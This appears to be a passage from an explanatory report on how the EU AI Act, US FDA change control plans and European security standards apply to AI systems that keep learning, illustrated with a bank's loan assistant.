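The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. An assistant that explains fees and pays small refunds probably isn't high-risk. If the bank started using it to score loan applications, it would become high-risk even if the weights stayed the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a company uses a general-purpose system to rank job applicants and takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider.

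The main security requirements are in Article 15 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. For example, if a loan assistant trained on its own past decisions and had wrongly refused applicants from one district, those refusals could teach the next version to refuse more applicants from there.

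Article 15 also requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pre-trained components. This wording seems broad enough to cover a web page whose text reaches the dataset through innocent customers' chats. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but does not specify a test, a quarantine period or an acceptable failure rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and possible difficulties in applying them.

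These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

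The new regulation also links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system covered by both laws will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The rule on feedback loops is among the article's robustness requirements, so a provider would presumably still have to meet it separately.

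### Changes fixed in advance

Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If every training run counted as a substantial modification, a bank that retrained its loan assistant monthly would need twelve assessments a year.

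The Act avoids this with an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A monthly run that a person has to approve may not be automatic in this sense. The bank could then rely on the general definition of a substantial change, which also excludes planned changes.

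Nobody can predict how April's chats will change the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that reliably bounds in advance how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. But the bank can decide in advance which models it will refuse to release, which might include any version whose error rate differs by more than one percentage point between men and women. The fixed tests would then provide evidence that each release stayed within the plan, at least for the behaviour they measure.

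CERRE supports a similar reading, since it says that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It does not settle harder cases, such as a recruitment tool that a company regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, with slight shifts in performance between demographic groups. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026.

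A change can also stay within the plan for one system and cause problems in another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, and it may now perform worse because its developers tested it with the old scores. If the bank's assistant passed its assessments to a separate fraud detector, the bank would have to test the two together after every run.

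A high-risk system that enters service before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union's regulation does not specify whether regular retraining is a significant change in design. The exception for continued learning doesn't settle the matter, because it covers changes that the provider determined in advance at the initial conformity assessment, and an older system has no such assessment. A bank that launched a loan assistant in November 2027 and retrained it every month might argue for years that the assistant's design had stayed the same.

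### US law on medical devices

The US has a more developed version of the same idea for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

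The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan for changes have three parts. The first describes the changes. The second is a protocol for the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the release of updates. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. For software that detects tumours in X-rays, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test set.

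The law is binding, but a manufacturer can take a different approach from the one the guidance recommends. Neither applies to a bank, but the plan is a good model for the bank's own documents because the bank would have to choose the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise, engineers who have spent two weeks on a new model may be tempted to lower the mark.

### Standards and advice

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI systems, is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. It calls for separate environments for developing and tuning models. It also says developers should repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, and should treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. Limiting the new tests to major updates is a weakness, because twelve small updates can change a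 model as much as one large one. The bank can avoid this problem by testing every monthly release in full.

The joint guidance on data security and ANSSI's recommendations are advice, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them. But they are much more specific than Article 15, and an engineer could build most of the April controls from them. If a bank suffered an attack that this well-known advice would have prevented, a regulator or a court might also ask why the bank had ignored it.

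Vallet's article is also advice, but it draws on binding data protection law. It treats a continual learning system as a succession of development and production phases, which may have different purposes and need different legal bases. So a bank that may lawfully use Ms Sato's message to answer her question can't assume that it may also train on the message. The two phases are easy to tell apart in the bank's monthly cycle, but in online learning they happen at once. The article recommends arranging performance measurements or regular audits before anyone turns on continuous learning.
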